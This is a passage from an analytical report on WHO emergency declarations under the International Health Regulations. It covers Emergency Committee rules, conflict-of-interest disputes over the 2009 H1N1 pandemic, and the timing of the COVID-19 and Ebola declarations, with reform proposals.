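Emergency Committees follow the general rules for expert committees where they have none of their own, and those rules forbid votes on scientific questions. If members can't agree, each may have a personal opinion, with reasons, included in the report. The ban makes sense for questions that evidence can answer, such as how a virus spreads. It fits less well with the question put to an Emergency Committee, which, as Heath argues, epidemiology alone cannot settle. A chair could argue that this question is not scientific and that members may vote on it, since the rules allow votes on other matters and do not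 specify whether this one is scientific.

Members have a right to record a dissent, but it is unclear whether they have a right to see it published. Article 49 obliges the Director-General to release the committee's "views", and a short summary noting that members disagreed might satisfy that. Dolea reports that divergent opinions go into the final report to the Director-General without names. The Review Committee that examined the COVID-19 response recommended a standard public statement after each meeting that includes any diverging views, the evidence and the reasons for the advice. According to Dolea's slides, the WHO has since adopted a single template for these statements.

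Leaving out the names makes it safer for experts to support a declaration that their own governments oppose. It also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a split among the experts followed expertise or nationality.

### The decision to convene

The largest gap comes before the committee meets. Under Article 48, the committee gives its views at the Director-General's request, and Article 12 involves it only once the Director-General thinks that a PHEIC is occurring. A Director-General who never forms that opinion need not consult anyone. No state can demand a meeting under the Regulations, not even the one with the outbreak or its neighbours. Governments that disagree could seek a special session of the World Health Assembly, but the Executive Board or a majority of members must request it, and the Director-General then has up to 90 days to hold it.

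By mid-2023 the Director-General had convened a committee for ten events, according to Dolea, and had declared seven of them PHEICs. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome, yellow fever and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018. Several well-known events are missing from her list because no committee met on them:

- the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010
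- the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011
- the outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in China in 2013
- the plague outbreak in Madagascar in 2017
- the Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2022

Some of these decisions were probably right, because the WHO follows far more outbreaks than expert committees could review, and a meeting itself attracts attention. Dolea writes that announcing a meeting on the WHO's information site for governments already amounts to an alert. This partly answers critics who want a level below the PHEIC, but it works only if the Director-General is already considering a declaration.

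A decision not to convene a committee leaves little record. A declaration produces a list of experts, a summary of their views and evidence that others can criticize. If no committee meets, the Regulations require no reasons, and mistakes at this stage are the hardest for outsiders to find. The Review Committee recommended that the WHO publish on its website how it decides whether to convene. The Assembly has also asked the Director-General to develop the risk assessment approach behind these determinations and to review it regularly with member states, but neither step would give anyone a right to a meeting.

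The Regulations set no deadline for the committee's first meeting. China answered the WHO's request for verification on 3 January 2020, and the committee first met 19 days later. In 2022 the United Kingdom notified the WHO of an mpox case on 7 May, and the committee first met on 23 June, 47 days later. The deadlines in hours apply to governments and to the consultation with them, but not to decisions that the Director-General makes alone.

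| Step | Actor | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the WHO (Article 6) | Affected state | 24 hours from its assessment | The Annex 2 questions, which the state answers itself |
| Report a risk seen abroad (Article 9) | Any other state | 24 hours, as far as practicable | The WHO must seek verification before acting |
| Verify an outside report (Article 10) | Affected state, at the WHO's request | 24 hours | If the state refuses help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should inform other states |
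| Form a preliminary view (Article 12) | Director-General | None | Duty to consult the affected state |
| Consult (Article 12) | Director-General and affected state | 48 hours | Without a consensus, the Article 49 procedure applies |
| Hold a committee meeting (Articles 48 and 49) | Director-General convenes, committee advises | None | The state may present its views but not delay the meeting |
| Decide on a PHEIC (Articles 12 and 49) | Director-General | None | Five matters to consider, including the committee's advice |
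| Decide on a pandemic emergency (Article 12) | Director-General | None | The same five matters |
| Inform states, then the public (Article 49) | Director-General | None | Duty to release the committee's membership and views and the evidence for any recommendations |

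## Choosing advisers and disclosing their interests

The Director-General can overrule an Emergency Committee, but governments and journalists judge a declaration partly by the experts behind it. During the first PHEIC, declared in 2009, the WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret for more than 15 months, and critics began to suspect that drug companies had influenced the members.

### How the Director-General picks a committee

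The Director-General draws committees from the IHR Expert Roster, a standing list of specialists, some nominated by governments and others selected by the Director-General. Under Article 48, the Director-General chooses members for the expertise a particular session needs, with due regard to a fair spread across regions, and decides how long they serve. No government or governing body has to approve the selection.

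The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, who may know the outbreak and the local hospitals better than any other member. A government worried about trade might nominate someone who argues against a declaration. To address this risk, the WHO's general rules for expert committees require members to serve the organization alone and take no instructions from any government. The committee also only advises, which limits the harm one reluctant member can do.

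The 2024 amendments changed little about how advisers are chosen or disclose their interests. The European Commission's comparison of the texts shows that Article 48 now covers events in several states at once but still provides for only one expert nominated by those states. The general rules for expert committees, which the amendments formally extended to Emergency Committees, require members to disclose anything that could create a conflict of interest. The Regulations themselves do not bar experts with conflicts or require the WHO to publish members' disclosures.

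WHO officials explained the procedure in 2010 to Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament. According to Flynn's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), experts declare their professional and financial interests, including research money and consultancy fees from drug companies. An expert with a conflict of interest whose knowledge is valuable may join the general discussion but may not help make recommendations. Given the events of 2009, Flynn doubted that this was enough.

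### Two alerts for one virus

In early 2009, doctors in Mexico saw unusually many cases of flu-like illness, some severe and in young, healthy people. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican patients had the same new H1N1 influenza virus as two children in California. Margaret Chan, the Director-General, convened an Emergency Committee by telephone on 25 April. The members heard from Mexican and American officials and agreed that the event was a PHEIC, and Chan declared it one the same day.

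The committee also had to advise on a separate alert, the WHO's scale of pandemic phases. The scale came from planning guidance that the WHO had first issued in 1999, and the treaty did not mention it. The phases applied only to influenza and showed governments how far a new virus had spread, so they knew which parts of their national plans to use. A PHEIC, by contrast, can involve any health hazard and rests on the Director-General's judgement. The WHO posted revised guidance on 25 April, the day the committee first met.

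| Date | PHEIC | Pandemic phase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Declared | Stays at 3 |
| 27 April 2009 | Continues | Raised to 4 |
| 29 April 2009 | Continues | Raised to 5 |
| 11 June 2009 | Continues | Raised to 6, a pandemic |
| 10 August 2010 | Ended | Phase 6 ended |

Before the move to phase 5, Chan consulted only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. They agreed that the virus was spreading from person to person in two countries of one WHO region, which met the criterion. They arranged to inform the other members before the announcement but did not ask for their advice.

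Phase 6, the WHO's highest alert level, also required sustained community outbreaks in a country in another region. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, and on 11 June the full committee advised unanimously that the criterion was met. Announcing the pandemic that evening, Chan said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients were recovering quickly, often without treatment.

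### What phase 6 was worth

After the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, several European governments signed what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, which would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. Declaring a PHEIC alone did not activate them, so the non-binding guidance had larger financial consequences than the treaty.

France ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine and cancelled 50 million. By March 2010, 5.7 million people there had received the vaccine. The government's vaccine bill was €365 million, and 25 million doses were due to expire at the end of the year. Flynn cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that manufacturers would make $7 billion to $10 billion from H1N1 vaccines in 2009. Poland made no large purchase because its health minister objected to the price and to a demand that the state accept liability for side effects.

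The contracts gave manufacturers a reason to want phase 6, but this does not show that they influenced the decision. The drug industry news site PharmiWeb reported that journalists at *Nature* had found large orders from the United Kingdom, France and Canada made before the declaration on 11 June. An industry site has reasons to favour evidence that defends manufacturers. If the dates are right, those governments did not need the declaration to start buying, although other contracts may have depended on it.

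### The changed description of a pandemic

Until early May 2009, a page on the WHO's website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO then replaced this with a statement that they can be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and former parliamentarian, told a Council of Europe hearing in January 2010 that only this change had made the pandemic declaration possible.

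The WHO replied that it had never changed the definition, since the official criteria were those for the phases, and none had ever required a severe disease. Its written answers to Flynn quote the criteria from all three editions of the guidance:

- **1999:** a new virus had spread to several countries, with disease patterns indicating that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population.
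- **2005:** "increased and sustained transmission in general population".
- **2009:** sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions.

The WHO's reply is inconsistent with the 1999 text, which included likely serious illness and death in its description. Wodarg's argument fails because the 2005 text, which was in force when the virus appeared, did not mention severity in its criterion for a pandemic. H1N1 would have met the 2005 criterion as well as the 2009 one, which was, if anything, stricter about geography. The website change therefore did not make the declaration possible.

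The valid criticism concerns the WHO's conduct. It rewrote a public description of a pandemic during an outbreak, without notice, and a spokeswoman later called the old wording an error. Governments had also written their plans for a severe disease. Klaus Stöhr, who had run the WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said that planners had always assumed one, and that phase 6 was meant to trigger national plans whether or not a government thought the matter urgent. Flynn cites reports that the United Kingdom, Japan, China and others had urged the WHO before 11 June to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic.

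### The allegations of June 2010

In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the medical journal *BMJ* on 4 June 2010, Cohen and Carter reported a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London and made two main complaints.

In 2004 the WHO published guidelines on vaccines and antivirals that led governments to stockpile antiviral drugs in the years before the pandemic. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antivirals, confirmed to journalists that Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other annexes, had also taken money from manufacturers. All three had been open about such ties or said that the WHO required declarations, and Monto and Nicholson had disclosed theirs in medical journals. But the guidelines mentioned none of these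 ties, and Chan's office refused to release the declarations.

The Emergency Committee had 16 members, and the WHO had named only the chair, John Mackenzie. To find the rest, the journalists emailed about 15 influenza specialists from the roster of some 160 experts and confirmed three names: Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro. GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a pandemic vaccine and an antiviral, had paid Monto $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009. Wood had no personal conflict of interest but worked for a British public institute that tests vaccines and cooperates closely with their manufacturers. Tashiro, a Japanese government official, said he had to be free of conflicts of interest with private companies.

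Cohen and Carter present good evidence that the WHO handled conflicts of interest badly, but weak evidence that companies brought about the pandemic declaration. Documents and the experts' own emails support the criticism of the WHO, which did not produce the declarations of interest that might have answered it. Cohen and Carter asked whether manufacturers had supporters on the committee who pressed for a pandemic to be declared, but they did not show that any member had done so. Most of their material on payments concerns guidelines written five years earlier.

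Flynn's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, appeared in the same week. It grew out of a December 2009 motion by Wodarg titled "Faked pandemics". Flynn accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money, frightening people without good reason and making decisions that outsiders could not examine. He drew on two public hearings, a visit to Geneva, the WHO's written answers and the *BMJ*'s findings. His evidence on waste and secrecy is specific, but on commercial influence he reports only suspicion. He acknowledges that, without the members' names, anyone looking into that influence depended on investigative journalists.

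Chan answered the *BMJ* in a letter on 8 June: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, 2010). The WHO still did not name the committee's members. On 24 June the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted a resolution based on its report by Flynn, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). Sixty of the 62 members who voted supported it, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). The resolution could embarrass the WHO but not compel it to act, because the WHO does not answer to the Council of Europe.

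### The Fineberg review

The WHO had already commissioned its own inquiry. In January 2010, its Executive Board welcomed Chan's proposal for a Review Committee under the Regulations. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the review. Cohen and Carter questioned its independence because 13 of its 29 members were on the expert roster and one, Mackenzie, chaired the committee under investigation. Mackenzie resigned from the review partway through and testified before it. The reviewers had access to internal WHO documents, signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers, and took testimony in meetings open to the press.

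WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (May 2011) found no malfeasance and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence the WHO's decisions. It also argued that the timing did not fit the accusation. The WHO had held back phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions, which is hard to explain if it wanted to activate contracts quickly.

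Their criticisms of procedure agree with much of what the *BMJ* and Flynn had complained about:

- The WHO kept the members' names secret for the whole emergency. Its practice for expert committees was to release names only at the end of a meeting, which often lasted a day, and it kept to this practice for a committee that served for well over a year.
- Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. The WHO decided that none of these was serious enough to exclude anyone, but published them only in August 2010.
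- Chan consulted only part of the committee before phase 5.
- The WHO altered its online description of a pandemic without explanation and was then reluctant to admit that it had caused confusion.
- It stopped routine press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6.

The finding on commercial influence deserves more weight than the critics' suspicions, because the reviewers saw papers that the journalists and Flynn did not. But the reviewers could detect only attempts to influence decisions that would have left a record or that a witness would have admitted. They could not rule out a slower influence, in which specialists who have spent years preparing for a deadly pandemic, often alongside drug companies, come to share a view of the danger. Fineberg had warned in 1978, after an earlier swine flu scare in the United States, that influenza panels tend toward "group think". His committee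 explained the response more generously, saying that public health officials believe they should err on the side of safety.

The review recommended that the WHO name proposed members and disclose their relevant relationships, then invite public comment during a probationary period. Members could start work at once, so this would not delay an urgent meeting. The review also called for a designated ethics officer, clear standards for disqualifying experts, and a wider range of skills on the committee, including risk communication. It proposed replacing the phases with a simpler scale, perhaps of three levels. The middle level resembles the intermediate alert that states declined to add in 2024. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly urged member states in May 2011 to support all 15 recommendations.

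### How many people died

Much of the anger in 2010 arose because far fewer people seemed to have died than officials had feared. The British health department had first warned of about 65,000 deaths, but the country had recorded 360 by January 2010. Worldwide, laboratories had confirmed 17,919 deaths, the figure Flynn used, by 25 April 2010, and about 18,400 by the time the emergency ended.

Laboratory-confirmed deaths are a small part of the total, because most people who die of influenza are never tested, particularly in poor countries. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and her colleagues used a model to estimate, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, that about 284,000 people died in the pandemic's first year (range roughly 152,000 to 575,000). The WHO's usual estimate for seasonal influenza, also based on models, is 250,000 to 500,000 deaths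 a year. The pandemic looks less than a tenth as deadly as an ordinary season when its confirmed deaths are compared with the WHO's estimate, but the modelled totals are similar.

The totals were similar, but seasonal influenza mostly kills old people, whereas 87% of those who died in the pandemic in the United States were under 65. The risk to children there was seven times that of a typical season.

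Even so, the pandemic killed fewer people than first feared. In August 2009, advisers to the US president published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, but later estimates put the toll at roughly 12,000. The reviewers argued that critics should judge the WHO by what it knew at the time. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Governments had to decide whether to order vaccine when figures like these were the best available. This is a better defence of the mid-2009 orders than of the WHO's decision to stay at phase 6 until August 2010, by which time it had observed the virus through a winter in each hemisphere.

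### Secrecy against disclosure

The WHO said it kept the names secret to protect members' privacy and to shield them from pressure by companies and others. The concern about pressure was reasonable, since one expert's opinion can affect orders worth billions and the trade of whole countries. But secrecy was a poor defence against it. Two journalists identified three members by email, and a company that worked with influenza specialists every week could probably have done the same. The public and other scientists were the least likely to find out who the members were.

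The WHO's standing advisers on vaccines, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, did publish their names and summaries of their interests throughout. David Salisbury, who chaired the group, told Cohen and Carter that the Emergency Committee's secrecy had harmed his members, because journalists abused them for that committee's decisions. He accepted secrecy where disclosure would put people in danger, as in advice on bioterrorism, but did not think influenza was such a case.

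Some good candidates may decline to serve if being named exposes them to such abuse. Fineberg's committee recommended that the WHO publish members' names and interests but keep their deliberations private so that they can speak frankly. This is the better arrangement, because outsiders need to know about a member's income from a vaccine manufacturer more than what the member said in a meeting.

Even if the WHO publishes experts' interests, it must still decide which ones should disqualify an expert. Nicholson argued that companies and the scientists they pay have some of the best information about new drugs, so excluding those scientists could leave the WHO ignorant. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, told the journalists that the WHO should consult such experts but keep them off any committee that makes decisions. Fineberg similarly told the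 *BMJ* that disclosure is not enough for experts whose judgement influences policy. WHO officials told Flynn that they already followed a rule like Mintzes's, but outsiders could not check whether they did so in 2009 because the WHO published neither the experts' interests nor its reasons for clearing them.

Disclosure has improved since then. The WHO now lists Emergency Committee members on its website, and according to its published statements on COVID-19 and mpox meetings, staff asked members about conflicts of interest. The amended Article 49 requires the Director-General to publish the committee's membership, so keeping it secret, as in 2009, would now break the treaty. A state that rejected the 2024 amendments cannot rely on the new wording, but it can still see the published list.

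The WHO must publish members' names, but it can choose whether to publish their interests and in how much detail. When it states only that staff found no conflicts, readers have to trust the staff's judgement. The Director-General also does not have to explain why one specialist on the roster was chosen over another, which leaves room to choose experts who are likely to agree.

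## Deciding when to declare while evidence is incomplete

Even with good advisers, the Director-General has to decide when to declare an emergency. Waiting a week improves the evidence but also gives the disease another week to spread.

An alarm over an outbreak that would have died out anyway drives trade and visitors away from the affected country, and governments may ignore the next alarm. Close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice in both the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to *Provoking Barriers*, an article on the power to declare emergencies. It argues that declaring an emergency may make this worse as long as governments face no consequences for ignoring the advice. Barriers do harm even when the alarm is justified, because they hinder the response and give the next government a reason to hide its outbreak.

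If a declaration comes late, people die whom earlier measures would have saved. *When does a major outbreak become a Public Health Emergency* (Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley, 2020) adds that without a declaration, governments and donors may assume nothing urgent is happening.

### What a week's wait costs

The harm from waiting to declare depends mostly on the doubling time, the number of days in which cases double. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) that COVID-19 grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January 2020, doubling about every four days. In the Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported in August 2018, cases rose from 216 to 2,501 in nine months, doubling about every 77 days. Over four weeks, 100 cases would grow to about 12,800 at the first rate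 and about 130 at the second.

| Wait | Cases if they double every 4 days | Cases if they double every 77 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 week | 336 | 107 |
| 2 weeks | 1,131 | 113 |
| 4 weeks | 12,800 | 129 |

Suppose that a false alarm does as much harm as 50 extra cases, that a declaration stops all further spread, and that one more week would show for certain whether the outbreak is dangerous. For the fast disease, waiting adds 236 cases if the danger is real, so declaring at once is better if the chance of real danger is above 50 ÷ (50 + 236), or about 17%. For the slow disease, waiting adds only 7 cases, so the chance would have to be above about 88%.

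The figure of 50 is invented, and no declaration stops a disease outright. If governments' reaction prevented only a tenth of the spread, the threshold for the fast disease would rise from 17% to about 68%. The case for declaring early therefore depends heavily on how governments respond. The example also includes only one decision to wait. A Director-General who judges that each week's delay does little harm can keep waiting, and the combined harm may be large.

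### The decision on COVID-19

The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 by three routes, all based on Chinese news reports or public notices. Health officials in Taiwan emailed to ask about the reports, a monitoring system picked up a post on the disease-alert site ProMED, and the WHO's office in China read a city bulletin about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. On 5 January the WHO alerted all governments. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 20 January Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers.

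The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January and split over whether to declare a PHEIC. According to Durrheim and colleagues, it said it lacked key facts from China. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, recalled the members the next day, when Chinese officials described chains of infection four links long in Wuhan and clusters outside Hubei province. The statement published afterwards (WHO, 2020) includes an early estimate that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others and reports that a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. Several members still thought it too early to declare, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of a PHEIC. The committee offered to meet again in about ten days, and Tedros reconvened it after seven.

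| Meeting | Confirmed cases in China | Deaths in China | Confirmed cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 309 | 6 | 5 |
| 23 January | 557 | 17 | 10 |
| 30 January | 7,711 | 170 | 83 |

The counts for 22 January and the ten foreign cases on 23 January come from Durrheim and colleagues, and the rest come from the WHO's statements. Other tallies differ slightly. *WHO declares Public Health Emergency on novel coronavirus* (2020), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives 82 foreign cases on 30 January, while Durrheim and colleagues give 107.

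Confirmed cases in China rose 25-fold in the eight days after 22 January, to 7,711. A four-day doubling time would produce only a fourfold rise, so much of the increase probably came from laboratories confirming cases in people who were already ill. If the four-day rate held that week, about 1,900 of the 7,711 cases already existed on 22 January, six times the number the committee had before it. Early counts in a fast outbreak are therefore likely to be too low when the committee relies on them most.

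On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared a PHEIC that evening. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) attributes the change to the rise in cases and the number of additional countries reporting them. By then the virus had passed between people in three countries outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later examined this sequence. Tedros had appointed it at the World Health Assembly's request. Two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, chaired it. The panel used published studies, government submissions, interviews and internal WHO documents. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, but acknowledged that this judgement benefited from hindsight.

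The definition of a PHEIC supports the Panel. On 23 January the committee knew that a new virus was spreading from person to person and had reached several countries. The members' published objection was less about the event than about the alert, which they found too blunt. According to Durrheim and colleagues, Tedros's reason for not declaring was that there was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. This set a higher bar than the Regulations, which require only a risk to other states.

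### Ebola in 2014 and 2019

The WHO had set the bar too high before. In 2014 Margaret Chan did not declare a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa until 8 August, 19 days after the flight to Lagos that had prompted the WHO to change course. Durrheim and colleagues cite later reports condemning a four-month delay after the disease first spread internationally. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

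The Congolese outbreak of 2018 tested whether the WHO had learned from this. The government notified the WHO on 1 August 2018, and the Emergency Committee met four times before recommending a declaration.

| Meeting | Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 cases, 139 deaths | No declaration |
| 12 April 2019 | Outbreak continuing | No declaration |
| 14 June 2019 | Four confirmed cases in Uganda | No declaration |
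| 17 July 2019 | 2,501 cases, 1,668 deaths | PHEIC declared |

Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, objected on the day of the first meeting. In a statement from the O'Neill Institute (2018), which he directs, he praised the WHO for acting proactively on the ground but said the committee should have declared an emergency because the risk of spread was high.

The main difference from 2014 is that the WHO responded early on the ground in 2018. In 2014, it took a declaration to get the organization itself to act. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations meeting in July 2019 said that people had generally praised the 2018 response, but that aid agencies, health officials and especially international lawyers had criticized the refusal to declare.

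Defenders of the committee's decision to wait argued that a declaration might have led neighbours to close borders that health workers needed to cross. Some specialists also worried that using a legal alert to raise money would weaken its authority with trade and transport ministries. When the disease reached Uganda, the committee said the cluster there was "not unexpected".

The last reason is the weakest, because a health ministry that expects a disease to cross a border has, if anything, better grounds for calling it a risk to other states. The concern about borders is stronger, since a quarter of states had ignored the WHO's advice in 2014. But the Regulations don't list side effects among the criteria, and a committee that weighs them without saying so makes its advice harder to check. A *Lancet* editorial that Durrheim and colleagues quote called the process "more political than technical".

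At the outbreak's growth rate, waiting one more week did little harm, but the committee and the Director-General waited 39 weeks after the first meeting, and 1,529 of the 1,668 deaths occurred during that time. The lack of a declaration cannot be blamed for all of these deaths, because the response was already under way. Durrheim and colleagues note that the declaration coincided with more money and attention, and that cases then fell sharply. This suggests an earlier declaration would have helped, although other changes in the response could account for part of the fall.

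### Keeping China's cooperation

In January 2020 Tedros also had to consider how China would react. The WHO cannot enter a country without its government's permission, and in the first weeks almost everything known about the virus came from China. If he offended Beijing, he risked losing access and data. In 2003 Brundtland had publicly rebuked China for withholding information about SARS.

Tedros chose to praise China publicly. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January, and his tweet, reproduced in The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020), commended the authorities' "transparency". The committee's statement two days later used the same language and asked the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency* (Ravelo, 2020) reports that he told reporters the decision reflected the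 risk to other countries rather than China's handling of the outbreak.

WHO officials were privately frustrated. The AP obtained recordings of internal meetings from that month, and its report in the Los Angeles Times compares them with the public statements.

- **The genome.** A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus by 2 January, and two other government laboratories had done so by 5 January. The National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish without authorization. The sequence came out on 11 January only because a scientist in Shanghai posted it, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day.
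- **Patient data.** China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed information on patients and cases.
- **Notice.** Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that the government was sharing information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.
- **Pressure.** Michael Ryan, who ran the emergencies programme, wanted to "shift gears" and push harder. Officials worried about angering the authorities and endangering the Chinese scientists who had done the work.

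The AP concluded that the WHO had not colluded with China, contrary to President Trump's claim, and that China had given it little information. It thought the WHO had most likely praised China to get more. The AP could not share the recordings without exposing its sources, so the officials it named declined to answer questions, and outsiders cannot check the quotations in context.

An earlier AP investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), found from internal documents that top Chinese officials had privately decided in mid-January that they were probably facing a pandemic. They ordered preparations but played down the danger in public. When the government presented its case to the committee on 22 January, it had therefore held a graver view than its public one for about a week. The affected state's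 right to address the committee is reasonable, but a committee that hears mainly from that state relies on it to be candid.

The record does not show that Tedros delayed the declaration to please Beijing. He followed the committee's advice on each occasion, and its members had objections of their own. But praising China did harm, because other governments heard that it was being open and had quickly shared the sequence while WHO staff were saying privately that they lacked the data to assess the risk. Tedros could have kept the staff's complaints private without contradicting them in public.

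There is a case for his approach. WHO staff visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, and a joint mission with Chinese experts in February produced early evidence that lockdowns worked. Nobody can know whether a blunter Director-General would have got more access or less. But the most important early disclosure, the genome, came from one scientist who released it before his government did, and the WHO's diplomacy seems to have played no part in that.

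### Would an earlier declaration have changed the pandemic?

The Panel said the time from the first reports to the declaration "was too long", in a statement quoted in Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021). A faster declaration would not necessarily have stopped the virus. The best evidence for this is the Panel's own account of February 2020, which it called a "lost month".

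When Tedros declared the PHEIC, cases had appeared in 18 countries outside China, and the committee said it was still possible to interrupt the spread if governments detected, isolated and traced cases early. Only a minority of governments took comprehensive measures. Many countries did not begin concerted action until March, when the virus was already widespread or hospitals were filling up. According to the Panel, governments delayed because they did not fully grasp the threat or know what to do about it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how bad it would be.

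A declaration on 22 January would have met the same reluctance with less evidence behind it, since there were only five cases outside China instead of 83. Most governments would probably have waited, as they did after the declaration a week later. The quickest governments did not need a declaration, and a handful acted before they had a confirmed case. The places that contained the virus, such as South Korea, Singapore, Vietnam and New Zealand, had clear lines of authority, and several had experience with SARS.

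The Panel reviewed responses in 28 countries and found that those that acted early fared much better. It chose the countries to include the best, worst and median outcomes, and the early actors differed from the rest in many ways besides timing. The comparison is good evidence that early action was worth taking, but only weak evidence that an earlier PHEIC would have led countries to act sooner.

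The eight days might have mattered a little more for supplies. In early February Tedros warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits. Ordering a week earlier would have helped some hospitals but would not have ended a shortage of that size.

What the WHO told governments may have mattered more than when it declared an emergency. It alerted them to the disease on 5 January but described human-to-human transmission as a possibility until China confirmed it on 20 January. The Panel argues that the WHO could have told them to assume such transmission from the start, because new respiratory viruses often spread that way. With infections doubling every four days, those 15 days allowed a thirteenfold increase. This advice would have helped only where governments acted on it. The 30 January statement was poorly suited to making them act, because it discouraged travel restrictions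 and gave states no new duties.

The Panel went much further, claiming that its recommendations would have stopped the pandemic had they been in place. This was its judgement of its own proposals. The claim covers the whole package, including money, stockpiles and stronger national systems, so it is not an estimate of what an earlier declaration alone would have done.

### The Panel's proposals and what states adopted

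The Panel wanted to reverse what it saw as a bias towards inaction. Officials now act once the weight of evidence requires it, and the Panel would have them act on a presumption of danger until evidence shows otherwise. It proposed this only for declarations "where warranted", and gave respiratory infections as its example. This limit makes sense because acting on incomplete evidence is most worthwhile when cases double quickly.

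Declaring on early evidence risks many false alarms, because doctors regularly find clusters of unexplained pneumonia and most never become epidemics. If the Director-General declared a PHEIC over every cluster like the one in the invented port city, with its 14 patients and two infected nurses, governments would soon stop paying attention. The Panel also asked for clear, objective and published criteria, which could limit false alarms by stating how much evidence is enough, for example infections among health workers plus one exported case. Durrheim and colleagues similarly wanted experts to agree on epidemiological criteria in advance, and objected that the existing test mixes these with predictions about trade.

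States have adopted the less demanding parts of the programme.

| Proposal in 2021 | Position since |
|---|---|
| Declare on a precautionary basis where warranted | Not adopted. The 2024 amendments left the PHEIC definition alone |
| Publish objective criteria for a PHEIC | Not adopted. The Assembly has asked for a better risk assessment method |
| Make the Emergency Committee fully transparent | Partly adopted. The WHO must publish members' names and the committee's views, but meetings stay closed |
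| Give countries clear guidance on the day of a declaration | Not adopted as a duty. The Regulations set no deadline |
| Let the WHO publish outbreak information without government approval | Partly adopted. It "should" now inform other states if a government refuses help and the risk is large enough |
| Give the WHO short-notice access to outbreak sites | Not adopted |
| Set up an emergencies committee of the Executive Board | Adopted in 2022 |
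| Agree a pandemic convention within six months | The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement four years later, in May 2025 |
| Limit the Director-General to a single seven-year term | Not adopted. The term is still five years, renewable once |

Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had aimed to make COVID-19 the last pandemic of such devastation, but they wrote in The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) that "at the current rate of change, it will not be".

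Practice may have changed more than the rules. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) dates the latest Ebola declaration to 17 May 2026, when the two affected countries had ten confirmed cases in total. The 2018 Congolese outbreak had 216 cases when the committee first met to discuss it. However, the 2026 declaration is a single case, and the virus had already crossed a border.

The single term was meant to free the Director-General from needing governments' support for re-election. Tedros was halfway through his first term in January 2020 and won a second in 2022, so the concern was real. But China's main leverage that month was its control over data and access to Wuhan, and a Director-General who never needed another vote would have faced the same problem. The Panel's proposal for short-notice access to outbreak sites addressed that leverage directly, but states did not accept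 it.

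## Declaring without the committee's agreement or before it meets

In January 2020 Tedros accepted the Emergency Committee's advice both times it met, even though the outbreak probably met the definition of a PHEIC before he declared one. He has since declared two emergencies without the committee's backing, one over mpox in July 2022 after its members failed to agree, and one over Ebola in May 2026 before it had met.

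### Mpox in July 2022

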